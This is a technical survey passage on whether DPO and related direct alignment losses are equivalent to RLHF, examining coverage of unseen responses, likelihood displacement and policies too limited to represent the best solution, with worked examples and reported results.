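Without the margin and the division by length, SimPO's loss would be DPO's with a uniform reference policy, as Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) mention in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. With the division, the corresponding penalty is β Σ_y [π(y|x) log π(y|x) − π(y|x)]/|y|, which gives long responses less weight and does not depend on the original model. Adding the margin breaks even this correspondence. If 73% of people prefer one response to another, SimPO with γ = 1 learns a reward gap of 1.65 instead of the true gap of 1. SimPO's loss matches the Rao-Kupper loss for wins, but its data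 has no ties to balance the margin.

ORPO also drops the separate supervised fine-tuning stage. It uses p_θ(y|x) = π_θ(y|x)^(1/|y|), a typical probability per token, and the odds p/(1 − p):

L_ORPO(θ) = −E[log p_θ(y_w|x) + λ log σ(log odds_θ(y_w|x) − log odds_θ(y_l|x))]

The first term is supervised training on the chosen response, and the second compares the pair. By the argument above, minimizing the second term alone would solve an RL problem with an unusual penalty. Adding the supervised term breaks this equivalence because it raises the probability of every chosen response, even one that was only narrowly preferred.

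KTO, or Kahneman-Tversky optimization, drops the pairs. Each response needs only a label of desirable or undesirable, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) gives the loss in terms of a score s:

- s = β(log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − z_0)
- Loss for a desirable response: λ_D(1 − σ(s))
- Loss for an undesirable response: λ_U σ(s)

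Here z_0 is the policy's average KL divergence from the reference policy, and λ_D and λ_U weight the two kinds of label. The design follows prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

KTO uses DPO's implicit reward but solves a different problem. Suppose 73% of people call a response desirable and the two weights are equal. The average loss is then proportional to 0.73 − 0.46σ(s), so with z_0 fixed it keeps falling however large s becomes, as it would if only 51% called the response desirable. The direction of training therefore depends only on which label has the majority, whereas the RL optimum also depends on the size of that majority.

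| Loss | What it drops or replaces | Exact solution of an RL problem? |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | Bradley-Terry model | Yes, with win rate against the data as the reward |
| f-DPO | KL divergence | Yes, with the new divergence as the penalty |
| SimPO | Reference policy | Only if γ = 0, and with a length-weighted penalty |
| ORPO | Reference policy and separate fine-tuning stage | No |
| KTO | Preference pairs | No |

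### Attempts at a single framework

Several recent papers try to bring these methods under one objective. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) makes the broadest claim, presenting DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO, ORPO and GRPO as special cases of ΨPO. However, its theorem lists only DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF, a method with a hinge loss. The paper also changes the definition of ΨPO by applying Ψ to the difference between two log-ratios, whereas Azar and colleagues apply it to the probability that people prefer a response.

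Their version covers DPO and IPO but not KTO, which has no pairs, or GRPO, which trains on scored samples from the policy. SimPO and ORPO have no reference policy, and ORPO adds a supervised term. Even SLiC-HF, as Liu, Fang and colleagues give it, has no reference policy and includes a supervised term.

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, define a narrower family of losses that depend on the policy only through the difference μ(u_w) − μ(u_l), where μ is now any increasing function. The family includes DPO, IPO and f-DPO. Hu and colleagues prove that no loss in the family can improve the policy on prompts where the reference policy is poor without also changing it on prompts where the reference policy is already ideal.

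An ideal policy, in this objection, is one that gives each response a probability in proportion to people's preference for it. If 73% of people prefer the first of two responses and the reference policy already gives it a probability of 73%, DPO with β = 1 raises that probability to 88%. RLHF does the same, so the objection applies to the RL objective as much as to DPO.

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) starts from the proportional policy instead. It assumes that people's choices reveal the probabilities of an ideal language model, and derives one objective resembling DPO and another resembling RLHF with an added entropy bonus. Both objectives are new and have their own guarantees, so the paper does not show that the existing DPO and RLHF objectives are equivalent.

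A more formal attempt is an algorithm that reduces each loss to a standard form and compares the results. Gaikwad (2025) applies it to 33 methods in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* and puts DPO and nine others in one class. IPO and f-DPO fall outside it, and KTO and GRPO have no standard form at all. PPO is beyond the algorithm's scope because it does not train on pairs. These separations agree with the analysis above, but some of the claimed equivalences do not:

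- Gaikwad puts SimPO and ORPO in the same class. Per-token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 have the same odds ratio as 0.2 and 0.1, namely 2.25. The ORPO comparison term is therefore equal for the two pairs, but SimPO's score gap is almost six times as large for the second.
- Nash-MD is in DPO's class, on the grounds that its loss still relies on Bradley-Terry comparisons. Munos and colleagues designed it for preferences that no Bradley-Terry model fits, and in the example with unequal groups the two methods have different optimal policies.
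- A method has a standard form only if its loss always moves in one direction as the margin grows. IPO's squared loss falls and then rises, yet the classification includes it.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO Unchained*, generalize both the loss and the model of human choice in the DPO derivation. They allow any proper loss, meaning one that the true probabilities minimize, and a wide class of choice models, including ones in which people may decline to choose. Their framework also covers margins and length normalization. Their main theorem states that any valid pair of reward function and loss is compatible with any of these choice models. The theory can therefore justify many losses, but it gives little reason to prefer one over another. It also excludes cyclic preferences, because one of its axioms implies that if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, at least half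 must prefer A to C.

### Does the choice of loss matter?

Papers that introduce a new loss usually report that it beats DPO, but the new loss may have been tuned more carefully than DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses, including DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, under the same conditions. They started every method from a supervised fine-tuned model and searched at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. To fit ORPO into this setup, they moved its supervised term into a separate stage and gave its odds ratio a β. Both changes improved ORPO's results. The main experiments used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on TL;DR and UltraFeedback.

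After tuning, every alternative performed about as well as DPO or worse. Whether a loss used log-ratios or odds made little difference. Losses that compare the two responses with each other, such as DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, did better than losses that raise or lower each response's probability separately, mostly on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

Gorbatovski and colleagues trace the gap to biases specific to each prompt. This fits the theory, because anything that shifts the scores of both responses to a prompt equally cancels in a pairwise loss but not in a loss on single responses. KTO also scores responses one at a time, but it was not among the eight methods, and its main attraction is that it can use unpaired data.

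## Responses the preference data do not cover

A preference dataset compares only a few responses to each prompt, but a language model can write far more. The second premise of the equivalence argument therefore fails for every real dataset. The reward model's scores and the DPO policy's probabilities for uncompared responses both depend on how a network generalizes. Several papers argue that RLHF handles these responses better than DPO does.

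### Solutions that favor an unseen response

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, prove that every policy RLHF can produce from a dataset also minimizes the DPO loss, but that RLHF cannot produce every policy that minimizes the DPO loss. When a reward model fits the comparisons as well as possible, the optimal policy for that model fits them equally well, because the policy's implicit reward equals the model's score plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The result assumes that both networks can represent any function and that reinforcement learning reaches its optimum.

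The second half rests on a counterexample with three responses and a single comparison, in which y_1 beat y_2:

| | y_1 | y_2 | y_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimizes the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| RLHF policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a policy gives the preferred response y_1 probability a and the rejected response y_2 probability b, its DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), which is zero whenever b = 0. Zeng and colleagues point out that y_1 can then have any positive probability α, with the remaining 1 − α on y_3, a response the preference data do not cover. RLHF cannot give y_3 positive probability because its optimum multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, and the reference probability of y_3 is zero.

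The separation depends on a response having a probability of exactly zero, but a language model gives every token, and therefore every response, a positive probability. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) also treats the DPO loss as infinite for any policy that gives positive probability to a response the reference policy rules out, a convention that excludes the counterexample.

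Suppose instead that the reference policy gives y_3 a probability of one in a million. The comparisons do not determine the reward of y_3, as with C in the A, B, C example. At β = 0.1, a reward model that scores y_3 about 1.5 points above y_1 fits the data, and the optimal RLHF policy for it generates y_3 90% of the time. The two methods now have the same set of solutions.

RLHF and DPO still differ in how much probability they can give y_3. If the reward model can score y_3 at most 1 point above y_1, the optimal RLHF policy gives y_3 a probability of at most 4%, while DPO has no corresponding limit. The policy may also never sample y_3 during reinforcement learning, in which case training cannot reinforce it.

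Xu and colleagues tested the theorem with eight prompts and eight responses, using small neural networks as the policy and the reward model. Each prompt had a different best response, and the dataset covered only some of the prompt-response pairs. DPO raised the probability of several responses outside the data, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some of these responses too highly, but PPO gave them low probabilities and learned the best response to each prompt.

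This experiment does not have the artificial zero, because the reference policy gave the response a probability of 0.11. Xu and colleagues credit PPO's KL penalty, but that penalty pulls the probability back toward 0.11, not below it. So the reward model must also have scored the best responses higher than the ones it overrated. One small synthetic problem cannot show how often this happens, though PPO also did better in their language model experiments.

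### Global and local coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, object that the counterexample puts no limit on the error in DPO's implicit reward and assumes that people always prefer the same response. They show that DPO can still fail when the implicit reward is accurate on average over responses from the reference policy.

Suppose all true rewards are 0, so the reference policy is already optimal, and β = 0.1. A DPO policy whose implicit reward is 0.1 too low for y_1 and y_2 gives each of them e^(−1), or 37%, of its reference probability. The remaining 63% of the probability goes to y_3. If the reference probability of y_3 is zero, the KL divergence is infinite and the RL objective is minus infinity. If that probability is one in a million, the KL divergence is about 8 and the objective falls from 0 to −0.8. The implicit reward of y_3 is then wrong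 by 1.3, but that error hardly affects the average because the reference policy almost never generates y_3.

Coverage conditions limit the effect of such errors. Song and colleagues define global coverage as a bound C on the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) that holds for every policy π and every response. They prove that DPO's shortfall on the RL objective is then at most proportional to C times the typical error of its implicit reward. Without global coverage, a policy can be arbitrarily bad even if its implicit reward is accurate on the reference policy's responses, so DPO lacks a guarantee. This doesn't show that DPO usually fails, because training may not find such a policy.

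For a language model, C is finite but too large to be useful. If the reference policy gives a response probability 10^−30, a policy that always writes that response has a ratio of 10^30. Even good coverage is not enough if the implicit reward is inaccurate. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes a case where global coverage holds, but DPO's result still depends on how often each pair appears in the data because the policy class is limited.

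Local coverage requires the bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. This is enough for RLHF if the reward model's scores lie between −R and R. The optimal policy must score at least as well on the RL objective as the reference policy, which has no KL penalty. The optimal policy's penalty therefore cannot exceed its gain in reward, which is at most 2R, so its KL divergence is at most 2R/β. RLHF can enforce this limit because it measures the KL divergence on the policy's own samples. If the policy shifts probability to a response outside the dataset, that response starts to appear in the samples and is penalized. The DPO loss includes only the responses in the dataset, so it does not penalize this shift.

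RLHF's advantage depends on bounded rewards. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF fails on the same example if the reward model can give y_3 an unlimited score, but they defend the bound by noting that developers routinely clip or normalize rewards. Even with bounded rewards, the guarantee can be weak. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 20, and the optimal policy can make a response up to e^20, or about 500 million, times more likely than the reference policy does.

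### Adding a KL penalty to DPO

Song and colleagues' hybrid method, HyPO, adds λ KL(π ‖ π_ref) to the DPO loss and estimates this term on fresh samples from the policy. The samples need no labels, so HyPO requires no reward model or value function, but unlike DPO, it must generate text during training.

HyPO's extra term cannot provide missing information about preferences. If the data in the A, B, C example compare only A and B, many policies minimize the DPO loss. A very small λ selects the one closest to the reference policy, which gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.30, 0.48 and 0.22. The probability of C stays near its reference value of 0.20, but its true optimal value is 0.05. A larger λ moves the policy closer to the reference policy, so HyPO does not have exactly the same solution as RLHF even with perfect coverage.

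On the TL;DR summarization data, HyPO stayed closer to the reference policy and won more often, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Song and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback and found that HyPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO. They note that HyPO's win rate on summarization is still below published PPO results, which suggests that the KL penalty explains only part of RLHF's advantage.

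### A limit on all offline learning

Sampling from the policy without collecting new labels can control drift, but it cannot show what people think of the new responses. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound for any method that learns only from labeled pairs sampled from the reference policy. The bound therefore also applies to RLHF if its reward model is trained only on such pairs.

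In a worst-case example, the optimal policy is nearly uniform, but the reference policy strongly favors one response. The KL divergence between the optimal policy and the learned one shrinks no faster than the coverage coefficient (which is higher when coverage is worse) divided by the number of comparisons. If the reference policy makes its favored response e^5, or about 150, times as likely as each alternative, a learner needs roughly 150 times as many comparisons to reach the same divergence as it would with ideal coverage.

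Labeling fresh samples from the policy as it improves avoids this slow rate. Kim and colleagues also propose using a statistical design to choose the pairs before training. In their model, a response's reward is a linear function of known features. Under that assumption, the design removes the dependence on the reference policy's coverage and needs only two rounds of labeling. It is harder to apply to a language model because the features of real responses are not known.

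### Why the chosen response can lose probability

DPO often lowers the probabilities of both responses in a pair. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and defines it as a fall in the average log probability of the chosen responses while the loss improves.

Displacement can be correct. Suppose the data in the A, B, C example contain only comparisons of A and C, and the network generalizes correctly and ranks B above both. The optimal policy then lowers the probabilities of A and C and raises that of B. RLHF has the same optimum, so it also lowers the probability of the chosen response.

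Song and colleagues reproduced this with 100 responses described by 16 features, training on 10,000 comparisons among 50 of them. DPO and online reinforcement learning both lowered the average log probability of the preferred responses and raised the log probability of the best response, which was not in the data. In a second test, the 500 responses shared no features, so comparisons within one half gave no information about the other. DPO still raised the average probability of the unseen half, however bad those responses were.

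The choice of reference policy may explain part of the decline in the chosen responses' log probability. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues argued that if the chosen responses follow the reference policy's distribution, their average log-ratio equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. Any movement away from the reference policy then lowers their average log probability. Song and colleagues reply that, more realistically, the reference policy generates both responses in each pair. The average over chosen and rejected responses together then falls, but the average for the chosen ones can still rise.

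Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to an ambiguity in the loss. The usual derivation starts from a KL penalty summed over all responses, but they show that a penalty summed only over the responses in the dataset leads to the same DPO loss. With u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), each response contributes u log u to this penalty, weighted by its reference probability. This term is lowest at u = 1/e, not at u = 1. So if some unseen response has at least as high a reward as every response in the dataset, the optimal policy cuts each response in the dataset to at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference probability. This does not prove that training behaves this way, because the same loss also follows from the original penalty over all responses.

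### Where the probability goes

Razin and colleagues found displacement even when they trained a model on a single prompt with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the answer indicated whether the model agreed with it. The table gives the largest drop in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Some tokens that gained |
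|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |

The shift to other forms of "yes" is harmless, but training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make it say "Yes". Razin and colleagues explain this through the vectors a model uses to choose its next token. The model computes a hidden vector from the text so far, and a token's score is the inner product of the hidden vector and the token's own vector. If the token vectors are held fixed, a DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's, so whatever the two have in common cancels.

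Take two-dimensional token vectors in which the first number represents agreement and the second brevity. The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is (1, 1), and adding it to the hidden vector once has these effects:

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | (−2, 1) | −1 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| "Never" | (−3, 0) | −3 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
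| "Yes" | (2, 1) | +3 | 0.05 | 0.76 |

The training step improved the DPO loss by making "No" 63 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times. But because "No" is less negative than "Never", the step also moved the model toward agreement.

Other work emphasizes how likely a response was before training. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which DPO moves probability from most responses to the one the model already gave the highest probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reports the same pattern for a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on HH-RLHF. The two accounts are compatible because similarity between vectors determines how much a token's score changes, and a given change in score moves more probability if the token is already fairly likely.

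For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure, the CHES score. They compute it by summing the model's hidden vectors over each response, taking the inner product of the two sums, and subtracting the squared length of the chosen response's sum. They trained three models on subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The chosen responses' log probability rose in the subsets with low scores and fell further as scores increased in the others. Edit distance, which measures how much the text of two responses differs, did not predict displacement.

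### Harm to refusals

Displacement matters most when the remaining responses are mostly bad. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this point about mathematics, where few answers are correct and several studies found that DPO reduced performance. Razin and colleagues show it for safety. They sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, labeled refusals as better, and trained the same models on these pairs with DPO. Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates on test prompts fell by similar amounts.

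For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO therefore trained the models to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never", and probability shifted to harmful answers. The models generated the pairs themselves, so a mismatch between the dataset and the reference policy cannot explain the result. Even so, with two samples per prompt, nearly all other possible responses were never compared.

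### Remedies for displacement

Razin and colleagues raised refusal rates by training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Most of these pairs contained one refusal and one harmful answer. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but the rates fell again with larger shares. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term on the chosen responses also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. These tests measured only refusals, not how much either remedy reduces helpfulness.

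*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) likewise reports little decline in the chosen responses' probability with such a term, but includes no run without it. The term does not solve the coverage problem in general, because it helps maintain the probability of the chosen responses but does not correct how the model generalizes to unseen ones. Huang and colleagues prove that DPO with this term can fail even when the data cover a good response well.

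Other remedies change which responses enter the loss or how the loss scores them. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) adds a penalty involving the response that the reference policy produces when it always picks the most likely next token. Pipano and colleagues' SquaredPO changes the penalty from u log u to ½(log u)², where u is a response's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The new penalty is lowest at u = 1, so it no longer pushes down the probability of responses in the dataset. In tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO. But its implicit reward, β(log u)/u, peaks at u = e, so the loss provides no incentive to make a chosen response more than about 2.7 times as likely as under the reference policy, which is a small change for a whole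 response.

### χPO

Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, keeps the preference data and changes one function in the DPO loss. It replaces log u with u + log u:

L_χPO(θ) = −E[log σ(β(u_w + log u_w) − β(u_l + log u_l))]

They also clip the difference inside σ to keep it bounded. The new function corresponds to a penalty of β times the sum of the KL divergence and the χ²-divergence. The χ²-divergence is half the average of (u − 1)² over responses from the reference policy. It grows much faster than the KL divergence when the policy makes a response far more likely than the reference policy does. The KL part keeps every response's probability above zero, which the derivation of a DPO-style loss requires.

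If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the KL penalty can make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely as it is under the reference policy. Under the χPO penalty, the limit is roughly 11 times.

An example from Huang and colleagues shows the effect on an unseen response. The dataset contains ten pairs sampled from the reference policy, and the reward model must choose between two reward functions, which differ only on the rare responses a_1 and a_2. About 12% of the time, neither rare response appears in the data, so the reward model may choose the wrong function. These are the resulting policies at β = 0.1:

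| Response | π_ref | True reward | Learned reward | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a_0 (in the data) | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| a_1 (unseen) | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.00004 | 0.002 |
| a_2 (unseen) | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| a_3 (in the data) | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

DPO lowers the probability of both responses in the data and almost always outputs a_2, which is worthless. DPO's average true reward is 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the reference policy and 0.36 for χPO. RLHF with the usual KL penalty and the same learned reward has the same optimum as DPO, so it fails in the same way.

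The guarantee for χPO uses a third kind of coverage, that of a single policy. For a policy π, C(π) is the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses drawn from π. In the example, C is 2 for a policy that always answers a_0 and 20 for one that always answers a_1. With n comparisons and a well-chosen β, χPO's expected reward falls short of π's by at most an amount proportional to √(C(π)/n), even if other policies are poorly covered.

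| Coverage condition | What the reference policy must cover | Method with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Every policy | DPO |
| Local | Every policy within a KL limit | RLHF with bounded rewards |
| Single-policy | The policy used for comparison | χPO |

The proof uses C(π) to bound the reward model's error. If the typical error on the reference policy's responses is ε, the average error on π's responses is at most about ε√C(π). The χ² penalty equals C(π) up to a constant factor and shift, so it discourages the policy from shifting toward responses whose learned reward could be badly wrong.

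The guarantee assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the policy class contains the optimal policy for the new penalty, and the pairs come from the reference policy. The best β depends on C(π), which developers do not know, and the bound grows exponentially with the range of the true rewards. Huang and colleagues also prove that single-policy coverage is not enough when preferences can be cyclic.

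In a test on TL;DR with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, χPO had a win rate of 56.5% and DPO 55.8% at β = 0.05 after one pass through the data, a difference within the margin of error. At β = 0.005, the win rates were 50.6% and 14.7%. The gap also widened with longer training. The same β imposes a stronger penalty in χPO, so the results at 0.005 mainly show that χPO is less sensitive to a poor choice of β.

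The protection comes from the penalty, not from training directly on preferences. Huang and colleagues show that RLHF also gets a single-policy guarantee if it fits a reward model as usual and then uses a χ² penalty in the reinforcement learning stage.

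## Models too limited to represent the true reward or the best policy

The third premise of the equivalence argument concerns what the networks can represent. Rafailov and colleagues assume the policy can give any probability to any response, so it can always represent the optimal policy π*. A real network has a fixed number of parameters, and each one affects many responses. Raising the probability of one response may therefore lower that of a better one, and there might be no parameter setting that reproduces π*.

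When the network cannot represent π*, RLHF and DPO can produce different policies. The reinforcement learning stage of RLHF selects the policy that scores highest on the RL objective among those the network can represent. DPO selects the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the recorded choices, and that policy may generate worse responses than another one the network can represent.

### DPO as a projection

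In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Aditya Gopalan, Sayak Ray Chowdhury and Debangshu Banerjee work out what DPO finds in this situation. For a pair of responses, let p* be the true share of people who prefer the first, p_θ the share that the policy's implicit reward predicts, and n the number of times the pair appears in the data. If the labels come in their true proportions, the pair's average DPO loss is:

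−p* log p_θ − (1 − p*) log(1 − p_θ) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p_θ)

The entropy of people's choices, H(p*), does not depend on the policy, so DPO minimizes the sum of n × KL(p* ‖ p_θ) over all pairs. Geometrically, it projects the true reward onto the set of implicit rewards that the network can express.

If that set contains the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt, a single policy makes every term zero, so the counts n have no effect. Otherwise, fitting one pair better can mean fitting another worse, and the resulting policy depends mostly on the most frequent pairs. More data in the same proportions leads to the same policy.

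RLHF's reward model is also a projection, but onto the rewards its reward network can express, so RLHF can do better if that network is more flexible in the relevant way.

### A policy that gets worse with perfect data

The main example of Gopalan and colleagues has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1. They are labelled A, B and C here because their rewards differ by the same amounts as in the earlier example with those names. The reference policy now gives each response a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It equals the reference policy at θ = 0, and raising θ moves probability from B to A.

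Up to a constant, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0. C always lies halfway between A and B, although its true reward is below both. Each kind of comparison therefore calls for a different value of βθ:

| Comparison | True reward gap | Implicit reward gap | Value of βθ that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 1 | βθ | 1 |
| B over A | 1 | −2βθ | −0.5 |
| B over C | 2 | −βθ | −2 |

The policy favors B, the best response, only when θ is negative, but comparisons of A with C raise θ. Gopalan and colleagues computed the resulting policy for two mixes of comparisons. The table gives these policies at β = 1, along with the result of their method, AuxDPO, and the policy in this class that maximizes the RL objective.

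| Policy | θ | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, 50 comparisons of A with C and 5 of each other pair | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| DPO, 10 comparisons of each pair | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| AuxDPO, either mix | −0.50 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 2.20 |
| RL optimum | −1.00 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 2.42 |

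With the unbalanced mix, DPO favors the second-best response, makes the best one less likely and lowers the average reward below that of the reference policy. Noise and poor training don't explain the failure, because the labels are in their true proportions and the optimization is exact. Poor coverage doesn't explain it either, because the reference policy gives every response a probability of one third and the data compare every pair. The failure also differs from likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response can lose probability while still becoming more likely relative to the rejected one. Here B loses probability and A gains it, even though most people prefer B.

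Gopalan and colleagues prove their general results for large β, where the policy stays close to the reference policy. This example works at any β because the implicit reward gaps are exactly proportional to θ. DPO's solution for the unbalanced mix is θ = 0.4/β. At β = 0.1, θ is 4 and the policy answers A 98% of the time.

A reward model with a separate score for each response would learn the reward gaps correctly from either mix. The RLHF policy's average reward would then be at least as high as the reference policy's, because the reference policy is in the policy class and has no KL penalty.

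The failure requires an unbalanced dataset. If comparisons of A with B and of B with C are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction only when comparisons of A with C are more than about 3.6 times as frequent as either. Sampling pairs from the reference policy would make all three equally common. Public datasets are not guaranteed to have this balance, because their mix of pairs depends on which models wrote the responses.

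### AuxDPO

To correct the projection, Gopalan and colleagues first work out where RLHF would go if β is large. Near the reference policy, whose parameters are θ_0, the expected reward is almost linear in the parameters and the KL divergence almost quadratic. The RL objective then has its maximum at:

θ* = θ_0 + (1/β) F⁻¹ E[r(x, y) ∇log π_ref(y|x)]

The average is over responses from the reference policy. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the policy changes when its parameters change. In the example, the average is (2 − 3)/3 = −1/3 and F is 2/3, so θ* = −0.5/β.

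The reward affects this solution only through the average. Adding an amount δ(x, y) to the rewards therefore makes no difference to the RLHF policy as long as:

E[δ(x, y) ∇log π_ref(y|x)] = 0

AuxDPO adds such a δ to the implicit reward and fits it together with the policy. In the example, the condition requires δ to be equal for A and B but lets it take any value for C. At β = 1 and θ = −0.5, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are −0.5, 0.5 and 0, and adding 2.5, 2.5 and 1 gives the true rewards exactly. Every pair then has its lowest possible loss, so the counts no longer affect the result.

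The method relies on the large-β approximation, so at β = 1 it moves θ in the right direction but only half as far as the RL optimum. The DPO result for balanced comparisons, −0.43, is almost as good. The results are close because, when pairs are sampled from the reference policy and reward gaps are small, the logistic curve is nearly straight, and DPO's projection becomes a least-squares fit whose solution is the same θ* for large β.

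For a dataset of N pairs, AuxDPO trains 2N extra numbers, one for each response:

L(θ, δ) = −(1/N) Σ log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) + δ_w − δ_l) + λ ‖(1/2N) Σ (δ_w ∇log π_ref(y_w|x) + δ_l ∇log π_ref(y_l|x))‖²

The second term penalizes violations of the condition on δ. For large models, the program computes this term separately for each batch. It also averages over the responses in the dataset, although the theory requires responses from the reference policy.

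A more serious gap between theory and practice is that the theory assumes fewer parameters than possible responses, which leaves many choices of δ that satisfy the condition. A network with billions of parameters has far more of them than a dataset has responses, so the gradients of different responses will usually be linearly independent, and only δ = 0 will satisfy the condition on the dataset. Gopalan and colleagues add a term that keeps δ away from zero, so in large models δ may work partly as an adjustable margin for each pair.

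They tested AuxDPO against DPO, IPO and DPOP, a version of DPO that penalizes lowering the chosen response's probability. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The model got 25.4% right before training with any of these methods.

| Training data | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
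| Other MMLU-Pro questions | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

The AuxDPO experiments also measured how often models gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, using three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons. With Qwen3-0.6B trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, DPO lowered this accuracy by 8% relative to the original model and AuxDPO raised it by 18%. Gains were also large when training changed only the last layer or a small adapter. This fits the theory, because having fewer trainable parameters should make the projection worse.

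These are substantial improvements over DPO, but the experiments include no RLHF run, so they do not show that AuxDPO brings a language model closer to the RLHF solution. AuxDPO also used more memory than DPO, reserving 81 GiB rather than 26 GiB on most of the GPUs used for the 8-billion-parameter model.

### Four cases

The example has a limited policy and an adequate reward model. Shi and colleagues consider all four combinations. They assume unlimited preference data, pairs sampled from the reference policy and exact optimization, and they score each resulting policy on the RL objective with the true reward.

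| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains π\*** | Same optimum | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy class does not** | RLHF at least as good | Either can be better; equal if the classes match |

When both classes are adequate, RLHF and DPO both reach π*, as the equivalence argument says.

**Only the reward class is adequate.** RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy in the class. DPO also ends with a policy in that class, so it cannot do better. Shi and colleagues show that it can do worse, using the same kind of one-parameter policy as above but with a reward of 1 for A and B and 0 for C. Comparisons of A with C raise θ, comparisons of B with C lower it equally, and A and B tie, so DPO stays at θ = 0 and never learns to avoid C.

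RLHF can do better by favoring either A or B. At β = 0.1, a policy that nearly always answers A scores 0.89 on the RL objective, while the uniform policy scores 0.67. The one-sided policy falsely implies that A is far better than B. This error raises the DPO loss but does not reduce the reward, because A and B are equally good. Balanced comparisons prevent DPO's failure in the example of Gopalan and colleagues, but not here. However, DPO only fails to improve the policy here, whereas in their example it makes the policy worse.

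**Only the policy class is adequate.** Now suppose the policy can take any form, but the reward model must score C halfway between A and B. The same conflict between comparisons leads the reward model to give all three responses the same score. Reinforcement learning cannot recover the information lost in these scores, so RLHF leaves the reference policy unchanged, with an objective of 0.67. DPO learns to split its answers between A and B and reaches 0.96.

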